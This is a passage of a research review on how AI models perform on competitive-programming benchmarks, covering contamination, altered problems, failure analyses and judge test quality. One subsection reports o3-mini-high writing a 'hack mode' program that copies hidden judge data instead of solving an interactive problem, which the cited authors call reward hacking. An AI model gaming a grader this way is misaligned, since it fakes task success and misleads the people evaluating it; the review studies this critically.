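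The results by division are better evidence for Zheng and colleagues. A gentle curve would make a model's rating higher in rounds with harder problems. Instead, the average rating fell from 1456 in Division 3 to 1111 in the combined rounds. Something other than difficulty must have hurt the models, and a greater need for original ideas is a good candidate. However, Zheng and colleagues describe Division 1 problems as demanding original insights, and the average model did no worse there than in Division 2. The strongest model did best in educational and Division 2 rounds. Ratings also fell during the test period, so a division with more late rounds would look worse.

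Zheng and colleagues add that human contestants perform more evenly across problem types than models do. This is partly because problem ratings are calculated from human results, so the typical human performs at about the same level on every type. A segment tree problem may be rated 2600 because few people know the right variant of the structure or can write it without an error in two hours. A model that has memorized every published variant has neither difficulty, so for the model it may be an 1800 problem. The model's high segment tree rating then reflects an advantage in memory and accuracy, which is consistent with the template explanation. On problems without templates, the model may lose only this advantage and still reason as well as a good human contestant, so a lower rating there does not by itself show that it reasons badly.

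Three of the weak types, game theory, greedy and case work, were also among the five that improved most when o4-mini's medium setting had ten attempts instead of one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these problems can often be solved by guessing, because a contestant can assume a simple rule, write the short program and see whether the judge accepts it. In Colouring Game, a contestant can pass by guessing that a pattern continues, without proving it. A single-attempt score without tools therefore understates what a model can do on such problems when it can test its guesses, as GrandCode did before submitting.

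### AetherCode and problems that no contestant solved

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark by ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, tests the same generation of models on 456 problems from olympiads and university contests held between January 2024 and May 2025. It criticises LiveCodeBench Pro for relying on Codeforces, where contests have five to seven problems in two or three hours, which leaves little room for tasks that need long programs. It also objects to using the Codeforces judge for research, because the site bans automated access to it and limits how often people can submit.

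AetherCode comes with its own tests instead. The team collected more than 30,000 programs by human contestants, and 67 experienced competitors wrote inputs to make the incorrect ones fail. The finished tests accept every correct program in the collection and reject every incorrect one. This is a demanding standard, but the experts could see those programs when they wrote the tests, so a model's program could still pass with a mistake that none of the collected programs contained.

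The benchmark's top level, Extreme, consists of 20 problems that no contestant solved during the contest. With four attempts at each problem, o4-mini-high succeeded in three of 80 attempts (3.8 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in two. On the level below, both models scored about 8 percent. They achieved these scores even with answers limited to 32,768 tokens, whereas Zheng and colleagues saw o4-mini-high write up to 100,000.

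The model that scored zero on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier occasionally solved problems that no contestant had solved. Some of those may have been less difficult than their records suggest, like Problem C at the ICPC finals, which only four teams attempted. The two benchmarks also define their difficulty levels differently. o4-mini-high solved 65.3 percent of AetherCode's easy problems, compared with 83.1 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro's. Still, the scores fall gradually from one level to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what the model could solve.

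### Hard-tier scores in 2026

By early 2026, models had begun to solve LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems as well. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, gives scores for 16 models and settings on the problems from two quarters of 2025. Judging from the percentages and the total number of problems, the first quarter has 89 easy, 60 medium and 17 hard problems, and the second has 97, 57 and 13. The table below shows the percentage solved in each tier by five models, one of them with and without a tool for running Python code.

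| Model | Q1 easy | Q1 medium | Q1 hard | Q2 easy | Q2 medium | Q2 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.6 | 75.0 | 5.9 | 91.8 | 59.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 | 70.0 | 5.9 | 94.8 | 45.6 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.7 | 48.1 | 0.0 | 88.5 | 43.1 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini-high | 85.4 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 29.8 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 with Python | 91.0 | 45.2 | 2.2 | 89.3 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
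| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 88.1 | 39.2 | 0.7 | 87.0 | 27.6 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2 solved one of the 17 hard problems in one quarter and three of the 13 in the other, so its apparent jump from 5.9 to 23.1 percent is a difference of two problems. Over both quarters it solved 4 of 30, or 13 percent, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 31 percent. Gemini 3 Pro solved 2 of the 30. Yang and colleagues ran the much smaller Nemotron-Cascade 2 eight times on each of the 17 problems, so its 0.7 percent is a single success in 136 attempts. With Python it had three successes. Eleven of the 16 entries scored zero on hard problems in both quarters.

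The numbers are small, but GPT-5.2 solved more of the hard problems than its rating would suggest. Yang and colleagues estimated its rating at 2590 from 40 simulated Codeforces rounds. If the 30 hard problems were spread evenly between 3000 and 3500, the rating formula predicts that a contestant rated 2590 would solve about one. The result therefore gives no sign of a barrier at 3000. However, the scores appeared in March 2026, well after both quarters, so GPT-5.2 may have been able to learn some solutions that o4-mini could not.

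Later models have higher overall ratings on the benchmark. In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Zheng and colleagues' leaderboard with a rating of 2439, followed by GPT-5 with 2176. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page also lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2439, and it lists GPT-5.2 at 2393 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. A contestant rated 2887 would solve about 34 percent of problems rated 3000 and 3 percent of those rated 3500. The page does not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro solved problems at these rates, because it has no scores by tier.

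In September 2026 Ficek and colleagues reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, solved 83.8 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro problems with one attempt each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 78.2 percent. These figures combine all difficulties, and a model can reach them without solving any hard problems. Of the problems from the two quarters of 2025, 91 percent are easy or medium, so a model that solved every easy problem and four-fifths of the medium ones would score about 84 percent on that set.

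GLM-5.2's score also can't be compared with the ones from March. Across all tiers, Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved about 61 percent of the problems in the NVIDIA report but only 45.6 percent in the test by Ficek and colleagues, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from about 62 percent to 66.4 percent. A harder set of problems would have lowered both scores, so the tests must also have differed in how they ran the models.

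No developer appears to have published hard-tier scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so their level has to be inferred from other tests. If Google's rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think is accurate, that system should solve roughly three-quarters of problems with ratings spread evenly between 3000 and 3500. OpenAI's win in the AtCoder algorithm final also suggests much more than occasional success on very hard problems. The models of mid-2025 scored zero percent on the hard tier, but this is no longer true of the leading models.

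### Whether the weak types are still weak

No one has published ratings by problem type, like those of Zheng and colleagues, for the models of late 2026. But the overall ratings rule out weaknesses as large as those of 2025. Greedy problems make up 28 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro. If their share of the 222 problems in Google's test was similar, the test had about 62 of them, all rated above 1500. A model that performed at only 1500 on greedy problems would have failed more than half of these, including many rated far below 3455, and could not have earned an overall rating near that.

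The AtCoder final also shows that leading systems can solve at least some observation-heavy problems that are too hard for nearly everyone. They may still be several hundred rating points weaker on such problems than on those with a known template. An overall rating would hide this gap because it averages over problem types.

The newer comparisons by type use problems that are too easy or too few to settle this. *PerfArena* (2026), a test from November, uses 99 LeetCode problems in seven programming languages. GPT-6 Astra solved 99 percent of the hardest third, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 97 percent. Every model scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on number theory, where GPT-6 Astra scored 90 percent. Number theory belongs to LiveCodeBench Pro's logic-heavy group, on which models were expected to do well. But *PerfArena* has only three number theory problems, so with seven languages GPT-6 Astra's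 score reflects about two failures in 21 attempts.

*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) separates type from difficulty by comparing types within each difficulty level, which is a better design than adjusting for difficulty with a formula. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 20 percent of the hard dynamic programming problems, 33 percent of the hard greedy problems and 47 percent of the hard graph problems. It did worse on dynamic programming than on greedy problems, the reverse of the 2025 pattern. But the percentages are consistent with about 15 problems per group, so the difference between those two types would be only two problems. The test also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, too few for the long reasoning that produces the highest ratings.

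The evidence of a lasting weakness is strongest for interactive problems. In an example from *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the program must find the third zero in a hidden list of eight digits. It can only ask the judge for the sum of any stretch of the list, and only a limited number of times. The contestant must therefore devise a strategy for choosing questions as well as a way to compute the answer, and the program must follow a strict format for the exchange.

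The benchmark has 322 interactive problems, compared with 21 in LiveCodeBench Pro. Li, Shen and colleagues tested 16 models and settings, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and report that even the best had limited success. Most failures came from a wrong algorithm, but programs also frequently broke the required format or made too many queries. Those last two kinds of failure suggest that models struggle partly because the setting is unfamiliar, as well as because they lack insight. Interactive problems also have little effect on most ratings, because they are a small part of most benchmarks.

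## Old, new and rewritten problems compared

A correct program doesn't show whether the model memorized the problem, reused a known technique or produced a new idea. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by comparing old problems with new ones, searching training data for copies, and altering familiar problems to see whether models can still solve them.

### Before and after the training cut-off

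A model can't have learned a problem that appeared after its training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. If it solves many older problems but few newer ones of the same difficulty, it probably remembered some of the older ones. The evidence is strongest if the drop comes right at the cut-off and comes later for models with later cut-offs, because a change in the contests would affect all models at once.

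Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found such a drop for GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*. They submitted GPT-4's programs for almost 5,000 Codeforces problems, and the table gives the percentage accepted with one attempt per problem.

| Problem rating | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1100 | 81.4 | 11.7 |
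| 1200 to 1600 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| 1700 to 2400 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

If the easiest group had an average rating of 950, the Elo formula gives GPT-4 a rating of about 1200 on the old problems and about 600 on the new ones. Even with five attempts, GPT-4 solved 94 percent of the old problems in that group and 20 percent of the new ones. *LiveBench* (2024) cites a finding by Roberts and colleagues that models' success on a Codeforces problem from before the cut-off closely followed how often the problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

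GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, and later models did not show the same sharp drop in performance. For example, o3 can't have earned its rating in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* by recalling the problems, because every round took place after the model's training cut-off.

Finding no drop in performance after a model's cut-off is weaker evidence than finding one. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite problems from LiveCodeBench, an older and easier benchmark than LiveCodeBench Pro, without changing the solution code. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the original problems from after their cut-offs, but this drop disappeared on the rewritten ones. Similarly, models were slightly worse at filling in missing words in the abstracts of newer scientific papers, but no worse at answering questions that a language model had written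 from those papers.

Zhang and colleagues think the rewriting made the old problems unrecognisable, so the models no longer benefited from having seen them. A benchmark of rewritten problems can therefore show no drop even if the originals were in the training data. The result also suggests that part of what GPT-4 had learned was tied to the wording of the problems, since a general command of the methods would still have worked on the rewritten versions.

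### Why ratings fell in early 2025

LiveCodeBench Pro shows a different kind of decline, across successive contests. Zheng and colleagues followed three reasoning models, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, and all three ratings fell sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points in a few rounds, a drop rarely seen among human contestants, and ended at about 1400. o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to about 1900.

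Contamination of the older rounds can't explain most of this. PPC Land's *new benchmark reveals ai coding limitations despite industry claims* reports that the problems were collected between November 2024 and April 2025. The training data for o3-mini and o4-mini ended well before then, so it shouldn't include even the earliest rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ended in January 2025 and could include some of them. Gemini did fall further than o4-mini-high, but the difference was less than 200 points.

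Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that problem setters were choosing tasks that models fail, to make cheating with AI less useful. At least one setter was doing this. The user chromate00, the main setter of Codeforces Round 1000 for Division 2, reported how the team had tested its problems on o1. In the first draft, o1 solved only one of the six problems, the third. The setters looked for a replacement until they found one that o1 failed, then made the original harder and used it as the fourth problem. In their last check, o1 solved only the first problem. They calculated that it would earn a rating of 911 in the round, compared with the 1673 OpenAI had reported.

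Within hours a commenter had used o1 to solve the first, fourth and fifth problems on the first attempt, and later the third. The setters' testers had never seen o1 think for more than two minutes, but it thought for more than seven in the commenter's video. The testers had also made only two attempts at the fourth problem and one at the fifth. A model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time will fail twice in a row about half the time, so testing with so few attempts misses many problems the model can solve.

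In advice to others, the setter chromate00 reported that o1 usually got the first one or two observations right, and that problems needing several small observations stopped it more reliably than problems needing one or two big ones. This differs from the view that the main obstacle is a single decisive insight. The evidence is one team's experience with one model, but it fits the old argument that errors accumulate over many steps.

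Zheng and colleagues note that contest styles may also have shifted for reasons unrelated to AI. Human cheating could have lowered the models' ratings too. If many contestants secretly submitted AI-written programs, the problems that models can solve would receive lower ratings, and a model would gain less from solving them.

A few unlucky rounds could account for some of the fall. In an extreme example from *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an NVIDIA report, the same 14-billion-parameter model performed above 2600 in Round 1015 and below 1000 in the Division 1 part of Round 1024, where it solved nothing in eight attempts per problem. LiveCodeBench Pro's formula is also imprecise for a single round. For a model rated 2100, seven problems spaced evenly from 800 to 3200 would give a standard error of about 260 points. If each end of the trend were an average of four such rounds, the difference between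 them would have a standard error of about 190. A fall of 400 points is roughly twice that, but measuring from the peak exaggerates the fall, since the peak is likely to include some good luck.

Later results make it less likely that luck explains the whole decline. Between the two quarters of 2025 that Yang and colleagues tested, o4-mini-high's score on medium problems fell by 22 percentage points, a drop that chance would produce less than once in 50 times. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also did worse on medium problems, while scores on easy ones hardly changed. Contamination again can't explain o4-mini's fall. The second quarter's medium problems must have been harder for models, either because they were harder for everyone or because they suited models less.

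Better data could identify the cause. If contamination were the cause, each model's rating would fall at its own training cut-off. If setters were the cause, ratings would fall most in rounds whose setters had tested their problems on AI models, and less at onsite contests, where nobody can use a model to cheat. The rating of the model used for testing should also fall more than that of an unrelated one. A drop caused only by a change of style should disappear when researchers compare problems of the same type and rating, and one caused by bad luck should disappear as they add more rounds. The drafts that setters reject would be especially useful, because they show what a round would have looked like without the selection.

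Whatever the cause, it did not hold models back for long. Gemini 3 Deep Think earned its rating of 3455 on rounds from later in 2025, when setters already had reason to choose problems that are hard for AI.

### Searching training data for copies

Developers also search for test problems in the training data. The simplest checks look for shared strings of words or characters. OpenAI's check for o3 used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, so similar texts should get similar lists. Ficek and colleagues removed all their evaluation problems, and duplicates of them, from their training set. Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode only on data older than the test problems.

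These methods can miss problems that share an idea but not their wording. Suppose a cook stacks plates in a fixed order and at each step may take away the top plate instead of adding the next one. Deciding whether the cook can end with a given stack is the same problem as Backspace, even if the two statements don't share a phrase. Checking dates can't rule out this kind of overlap, even in a prospective run, the cleanest guard against leaks, because a contest held tomorrow may repeat an idea from ten years ago.

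Problems with similar wording can also require different ideas. The USA Computing Olympiad sometimes uses one setting for several problems, but *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024) points out that their algorithms differ greatly, so seeing the solution to one may be little help with another.

Deng, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured how well embeddings find repeated problems in *CPRet*. They collected about 700 pairs that contestants had complained about online and sorted them into three levels. In an exact match, an accepted program for one problem passes the other unchanged, as with Backspace and the plates. In a near match, the program needs small edits that someone who doesn't know the other problem could make. In a method match, the main idea is the same but the details of the code differ.

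The researchers then hid the duplicates among more than 10,000 problems and scored each embedding model from 0 to 100 on how high it ranked them. Many general-purpose models scored about 20, and the best ready-made one scored 57. A model that Deng and colleagues trained for this task scored 74. Ordinary embedding searches should catch copies of a problem's text, but finding no match is weak evidence that the problem is new.

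Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for disguised duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data. For each Codeforces problem in their test set, they took the most similar training texts and asked another language model whether any was a duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9 percent of the problems, more often for easy ones. The standard cleaning methods they tried each removed at most 6.5 percent of the pairs, and together removed 10.9 percent.

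The 75.9 percent figure should be read with caution, partly because the definition of a duplicate is broad. A training text counts if it supplies the key insight for the test problem, even when that insight is a technique contestants would call ordinary knowledge. The judging model also wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates in a check against human labels. At that rate, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would almost certainly get at least one false match. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model review the matches, which should have removed many errors. They regard their figure as a lower bound because the judging model also missed real duplicates and they searched only part of the data.

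They also tested whether such duplicates raise scores, though not on contest problems. When they trained Olmo 3 on disguised versions of half the problems in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, its score rose by 2 points on that half and by 7 on the other half. Its score on a related benchmark did not generally improve. The model had apparently learned patterns common to the benchmark more than the answers to individual problems. Training on a contest series with recurring styles could have the same effect, and deleting individual problems would not prevent it.

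One way to lower the risk is to use contests that few people copy. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) takes 83 problems from regional ICPC contests and university examinations that are not on the major contest sites. Models are less likely to recall these problems, but they can still recall techniques.

### Success on problems that resemble earlier ones

If researchers can't remove every disguised duplicate, they can measure how familiar each problem is and see whether models do better on familiar ones. Deng and colleagues did this for 388 LiveCodeBench problems released after 1 September 2024. For each, they found the most similar earlier problem and compared that similarity with the tested models' average success on the problem.

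Success rose with similarity. The relation was strongest for problems of medium difficulty and weak for hard ones, which most models failed anyway. For easy problems, success fell slightly as similarity rose, because of a few unusual cases.

The study also compared o3-mini and o4-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On the most familiar problems, the models performed almost equally well at all three settings. On unfamiliar ones, they did much worse at the low setting but still solved a large share at the high setting. This pattern is hard to explain if the models were only recalling known problems, although they could have used the extra time to search through known techniques.

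The study can't show that familiarity caused the success. Problems that resemble many others tend to be standard ones, which may also be easier for people, and three difficulty levels are too coarse to adjust for this. The settings may also have performed alike on familiar problems only because those problems were easy for all of them. Human results on the same problems, compared at the same exact rating, would help answer both objections.

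### Altered problems

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties by changing a problem. If a model solves Backspace but not the version with plates, it was relying on the original wording and had probably recalled the problem.

Changing a rule tests whether a model can adapt a known solution. Suppose the rules no longer allow Backspace on an empty screen. Each Backspace then takes the place of one letter and deletes another, so it shortens the final text by exactly two letters. If s is "ababa" and t is "ba", the answer changes from yes to no, because five letters can shrink to three or one but never to two. The program that solves the original problem would still print yes, because it matches the last two letters and then accepts whatever is left at the front of s. The fix is to also check that the number of letters left over is even. A model that solves the original but fails this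 version has misapplied a technique. Even passing, though, does not require a new idea like those needed in the AtCoder final.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (*UniCode*, 2025) made such changes systematically. They gave a problem a new story, altered a rule, enlarged the input so that the old method became too slow, chained several steps together, or combined two problems. They used o4-mini to generate most of the new problems. For their main comparison, they made 132 altered problems from LiveCodeBench problems on which models had done well.

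Performance fell by 31.2 percent on average. Changing a problem's story had little effect on some models, but changing its structure lowered the performance of all of them. Chained and fused problems caused the biggest falls overall, though o4-mini's largest drop, 37 percent, came from larger inputs. These models therefore had more trouble with misapplying techniques than with relying on recalled wording.

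Part of the fall in scores is not due to memory, because chaining two tasks or enlarging the input makes a problem harder for anyone. The study has no human results to show how much harder. Models were also already known to do well on the original problems, so some decline was likely on any new set. Faulty problems explain little of the fall, since experts accepted 98.2 percent of a sample of 113.

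Zheng, Lin and colleagues then altered the problems a second time. Average performance fell by only another 7.9 percent, and that of o4-mini by 2.6 percent. They argue that the first change had already removed the benefit of memory. This is plausible for o4-mini, whose performance barely moved after the second change. Models also ranked almost the same on the altered problems as on LiveCodeBench and LiveCodeBench Pro, with correlations above 0.9 in magnitude. If ordinary scores depended mostly on remembered problems, the alterations should have changed the ranking more.

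*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) controls difficulty better. It changes one central element of the solution while keeping the wording close to the original, much like the new rule for Backspace. Programmers who had not seen the models' answers checked that the two versions were equally difficult. A drop between such pairs is much better evidence of a misapplied solution than a drop after fusing two problems.

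Remembering old problems can also lower a model's accuracy. *The Imitation Game* (2026) recasts Codeforces problems as stories meant to draw models away from contest habits and towards reasoning directly about the answer. The stories slightly lowered accuracy on problems rated below 1200 but raised it substantially on those above 2000. On hard problems in their usual form, models more often tried to recall the source problem or reconstruct its code, which apparently worked less well than working out the answer. *X-Coder* (2026) gives an example of a model that was running out of room, stopped deriving a solution and said it would give a known accepted program for the same problem. The model could have made that program up rather than remembered it.

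In one example of a change of scale, *UniCode* starts with a problem that gives up to 13 numbers and asks for the group with the largest product. A program can try all 8,191 possible groups. The new version gives up to 200 numbers and requires the group to contain exactly K of them. If K is 100, there are about 10^59 possible groups, but programs written by Qwen-Flash and a Llama model still tried to check them all.

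A fast program goes through the numbers once. For each count of chosen numbers, it stores both the largest and the smallest product so far. It needs the smallest because multiplying by a negative number can turn it into the largest. Suppose the numbers are 3, −9 and −8, and K is 2. After the first two numbers, the largest product of one number is 3 and the smallest is −9. Multiplying each by −8 gives −24 and 72, so the answer comes from the smallest. With 200 numbers, this takes at most about 40,000 updates.

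The new version is the same problem as AtCoder's "Multiplication 4" from 2020, which uses lists of up to 200,000 numbers. A model could therefore pass by remembering that problem, and a model that fails has missed a known technique rather than a new idea.

A fused problem from the same benchmark comes closer to testing an idea. The program must remove exactly k numbers from a list so that the rest can be arranged into a palindrome in which odd and even numbers alternate. GPT-4o and a Gemini model only balanced the counts of odd and even numbers. The list 1, 2, 3 with k = 0 passes that test, but no arrangement of it is a palindrome because 1 and 3 differ.

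A palindrome of even length has two equal numbers in the middle, so odd and even can't alternate there, and any nonempty answer must have odd length. Every number except the one in the centre then needs an equal partner, and the program only has to count such pairs among the odd numbers and among the even numbers. The observation about length is specific to this problem, but it is a small one that a strong contestant would find quickly. No study of this kind appears to cover the models of late 2026, or to include altered problems as hard as the ones those models have solved in live contests.

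## What failed and wrongly accepted programs show

A score counts the programs the judge accepted. Someone has to examine the programs to learn why some failed and whether the accepted ones should have passed.

### Ideas and code in 250 rejected programs

The olympiad medallists who labelled the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro also read 125 rejected programs by o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. Zheng and colleagues had them decide whether the main error in each program was in the idea or in the code. In the problem Backspace, for example, a contestant who moves back one letter after a mismatch instead of two has the wrong idea, while one who has the right idea but reads past the start of the string has made an error in the code.

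o3-mini made 34 more errors than the humans in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in the logic of its implementation. Only humans forgot to initialise variables or got the input or output format wrong, and o3-mini's programs almost never crashed. With 125 programs on each side, chance would rarely produce a difference larger than about 16.

These numbers show the mix of failures, not how often each side fails. Each group contains 125 failures, so if the model has fewer coding errors, it must have more errors of other kinds. Humans could also skip a problem when they had no good idea, while o3-mini had to write a program for every problem. The similar ratings still give the medallists' interpretation some support. If o3-mini loses fewer problems to coding errors than humans do but has a similar rating, it must lose more problems for other reasons.

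One such reason is that o3-mini could not run its programs. It had 45 more programs than the humans did that failed the sample tests printed in the problem statement. Humans normally try the sample before they submit, and Zheng and colleagues expect models with a terminal to fail it far less often. But many samples are short enough to work through by hand, like the six-letter strings in Backspace, and o3-mini could have done that in its chain of thought. A terminal would also only have shown that a program was wrong, so the model would still have needed a better idea where the original one was at fault.

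Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of failed programs by the leading models of late 2026. Error counts from earlier in the year are less detailed but support the same conclusion. In *Idea First, Code Later*, which tested GPT-5 and o3 among others, wrong answers were the most common failure. Compile errors came second for o3, partly because the category included answers with no code. When the researchers gave the models a written explanation of the correct solution, most models failed noticeably less often, so a missing idea had caused many of the failures.

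*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* counted 115 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6, of which 80 were wrong answers, 31 were compile errors and only one was for running too slowly. The study attributes the compile errors to long chains of thought that broke the answer's format. A "wrong answer" verdict is weaker evidence than the medallists' reading, because either a bad idea or a coding slip can cause it.

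*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (July 2026) bears more directly on whether models depend on templates. It sorts the failures of a system in which several AI agents solve, review and classify contest problems. The most common failures were choosing the wrong family of algorithm, using up the budget and getting stuck. Failures specific to one agent mostly involved the solver favouring familiar algorithms. A model that depends on templates should fail in this way, but so should many people, because they also start with methods they know. The paper's list includes no human results for comparison.

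### A shortcut on an interactive problem

The medallists noticed a cluster of o3-mini failures with the verdict "Idleness Limit Exceeded", which Codeforces gives when a program sits idle. Most came from interactive problems, in which the program has to get its data by sending queries to the judge. If the program waits for a reply to a query it hasn't sent, both sides wait until the judge ends the run.

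Zheng and colleagues looked at one such problem in detail, Codeforces 2073E, from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship. The judge holds a hidden expression that consists of n copies of x joined by minus signs and brackets. In each query, the program sets each x to 0 or 1, and the judge returns the value of the expression. The program may make up to 500 queries and must then print the expression. With three copies of x there are two possible expressions, ((x−x)−x) and (x−(x−x)), and one query can tell them apart. With 20 copies there are about 1.8 billion possible expressions.

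o3-mini-high, the model's longest-reasoning setting, wrote a program that asked no queries. It read n and then tried to read one more item of input. If that item was there, the program assumed it was the hidden expression and printed it as the answer. Otherwise it printed a fixed guess, with all the brackets nested to the left.

The model explained that it was using "hack mode". On Codeforces, a hack is an input that one contestant writes to break another's program. For an interactive problem, a hack must include the hidden data so that the judge can answer queries, but the program under attack never receives that data. In a real contest, o3-mini-high's program would therefore wait for input that never came, and the judge would probably stop it for idleness before it printed its guess.

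The program in a second answer made one sensible query if n was 3, the sample case, and printed the fixed guess for every other n. The model produced this program after less than a minute of reasoning, much less than for other types of problem, and wrote that the guess was almost certainly wrong for many expressions.

Zheng and colleagues call the first program an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. Outcome rewards make this possible. If a training system can't exchange messages with a program and instead gives it all the hidden data at the start, one that copies the answer from its input would earn full reward, and training would make similar programs more likely.

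The two answers don't show that this happened to o3-mini-high. OpenAI has not published the model's training environment. Many Codeforces statements explain how to write a hack for an interactive problem, so the model could have picked up the idea from ordinary text. It also described the trick openly instead of presenting the program as a real solution, and the trick would have earned nothing from the actual judge. Two answers to one problem also can't show how common such shortcuts are. A proper experiment would train two copies of a model, one with a judge that leaks the hidden data and one with a judge that doesn't, and count the shortcuts each copy writes.

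Zheng and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the weak second answer. They suspect that the model was trained with little emphasis on interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with a judge, so it fell back on generic code when no familiar pattern fitted. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), for example, removed all interactive problems when they built the public training set *CodeContests+*.

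### How newer models handle interactive problems

InteractBench, published in August 2026, tests whether later models can write programs that send the right queries to a judge program. Each of its 322 problems comes with a judge that researchers can run on their own computers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro drafted these judges. Li, Shen and colleagues accepted a judge only if it agreed with the official verdict on 30 human programs, half of them correct, and if it also rejected 15 other programs to which they had added small errors. Human experts had to step in for 31 problems. Where a problem's rules allow it, the judge may set the hidden data during the exchange, as long as the data fit its earlier replies, so that a program can't succeed through a few lucky queries.

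The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with one attempt per problem except in the last column.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | Hard, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 51.2 | 36.7 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 34.0 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 64.5 | 27.6 | 10.4 | 33.2 | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.8 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 6.0 |

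The two models that drafted the judges also have the highest scores. A judge based on a model's misreading of a problem would favour that model, but the judges were checked against human programs, so this probably has little effect. All these models date from 2025, and no one appears to have published InteractBench scores for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

To separate the difficulty of asking for data from that of solving the problem, the researchers also presented 150 of the problems in a form that gives the program all the hidden data at the start. GPT-5.2 solved 76.7 percent of these, compared with 51.1 percent in the interactive form. The gap shows that hiding the data makes the problems harder, but it would do so for anyone. In the earlier example, a program that can see all eight digits only has to count to the third zero. In this form of 2073E, the first program by o3-mini-high would be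 correct. Without human results for both forms, we can't conclude from the 26-point gap that models have a special weakness.

In the full test, 61 percent of GPT-5.2's failures were wrong answers, and 28 percent came from the exchange with the judge. Idleness, the fault that stood out in o3-mini, accounted for only 2 percent. It still caused 40 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-120b, which apparently treated some interactive problems as ordinary ones.

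When GPT-5.2 revised its program over five rounds, with feedback from each failed run, format errors fell from 14 to 4 percent of the remaining failures, while wrong answers stayed at about 60 percent. Feedback helped the model follow the rules of the exchange but seldom helped it find a better strategy. It solved 67.7 percent of the problems this way, slightly fewer than the 70.5 percent it solved with five independent attempts.

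### Wrong programs that pass

A judge can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong program. Suppose the tests for Backspace are pairs of long random strings of similar length. The answer is almost always no, because one random string can rarely be turned into another. A program that tries every combination on strings of up to 20 letters and answers no for anything longer passes the sample and thousands of these random tests. Only a long pair whose answer is yes would make it fail. If all the test strings were short, a program that tries every combination would pass even without the automatic no, although it is far too slow for the real limits.

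Researchers often face this problem because Codeforces and many other sites don't publish their complete tests. DeepMind made extra tests for CodeContests, a collection used to train AlphaCode, by randomly altering existing ones. Wang and colleagues checked 1.18 million of these and found that only 67.1 percent obeyed the rules of their problems. An input that breaks the rules can crash a correct program. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly every correct program, partly because of such inputs and partly because the collection had no special checking programs for problems with several right answers.

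In CodeContests+, one AI agent writes a program that generates inputs, including awkward and very large ones. A second agent writes a program that checks each input against the problem's rules, and inputs that fail go back to the first agent with the reason. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting inputs on 1.72 million human-written programs with known verdicts. The number of problems with reliable tests rose by more than 80 percent, with about 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as before.

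*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several sets of tests, including its own, on about 196,000 human-written programs for 7,538 problems. Half of the programs were correct.

| Tests | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

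CodeContests+ rejects far fewer correct programs than the collection it replaced, but it accepts slightly more wrong ones, probably because it contains fewer invalid inputs. Invalid inputs can crash wrong programs as well as correct ones, so a faulty test can reject a wrong program for a bad reason. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the few invalid inputs left in CodeContests+, and its tests then caught slightly fewer wrong programs.

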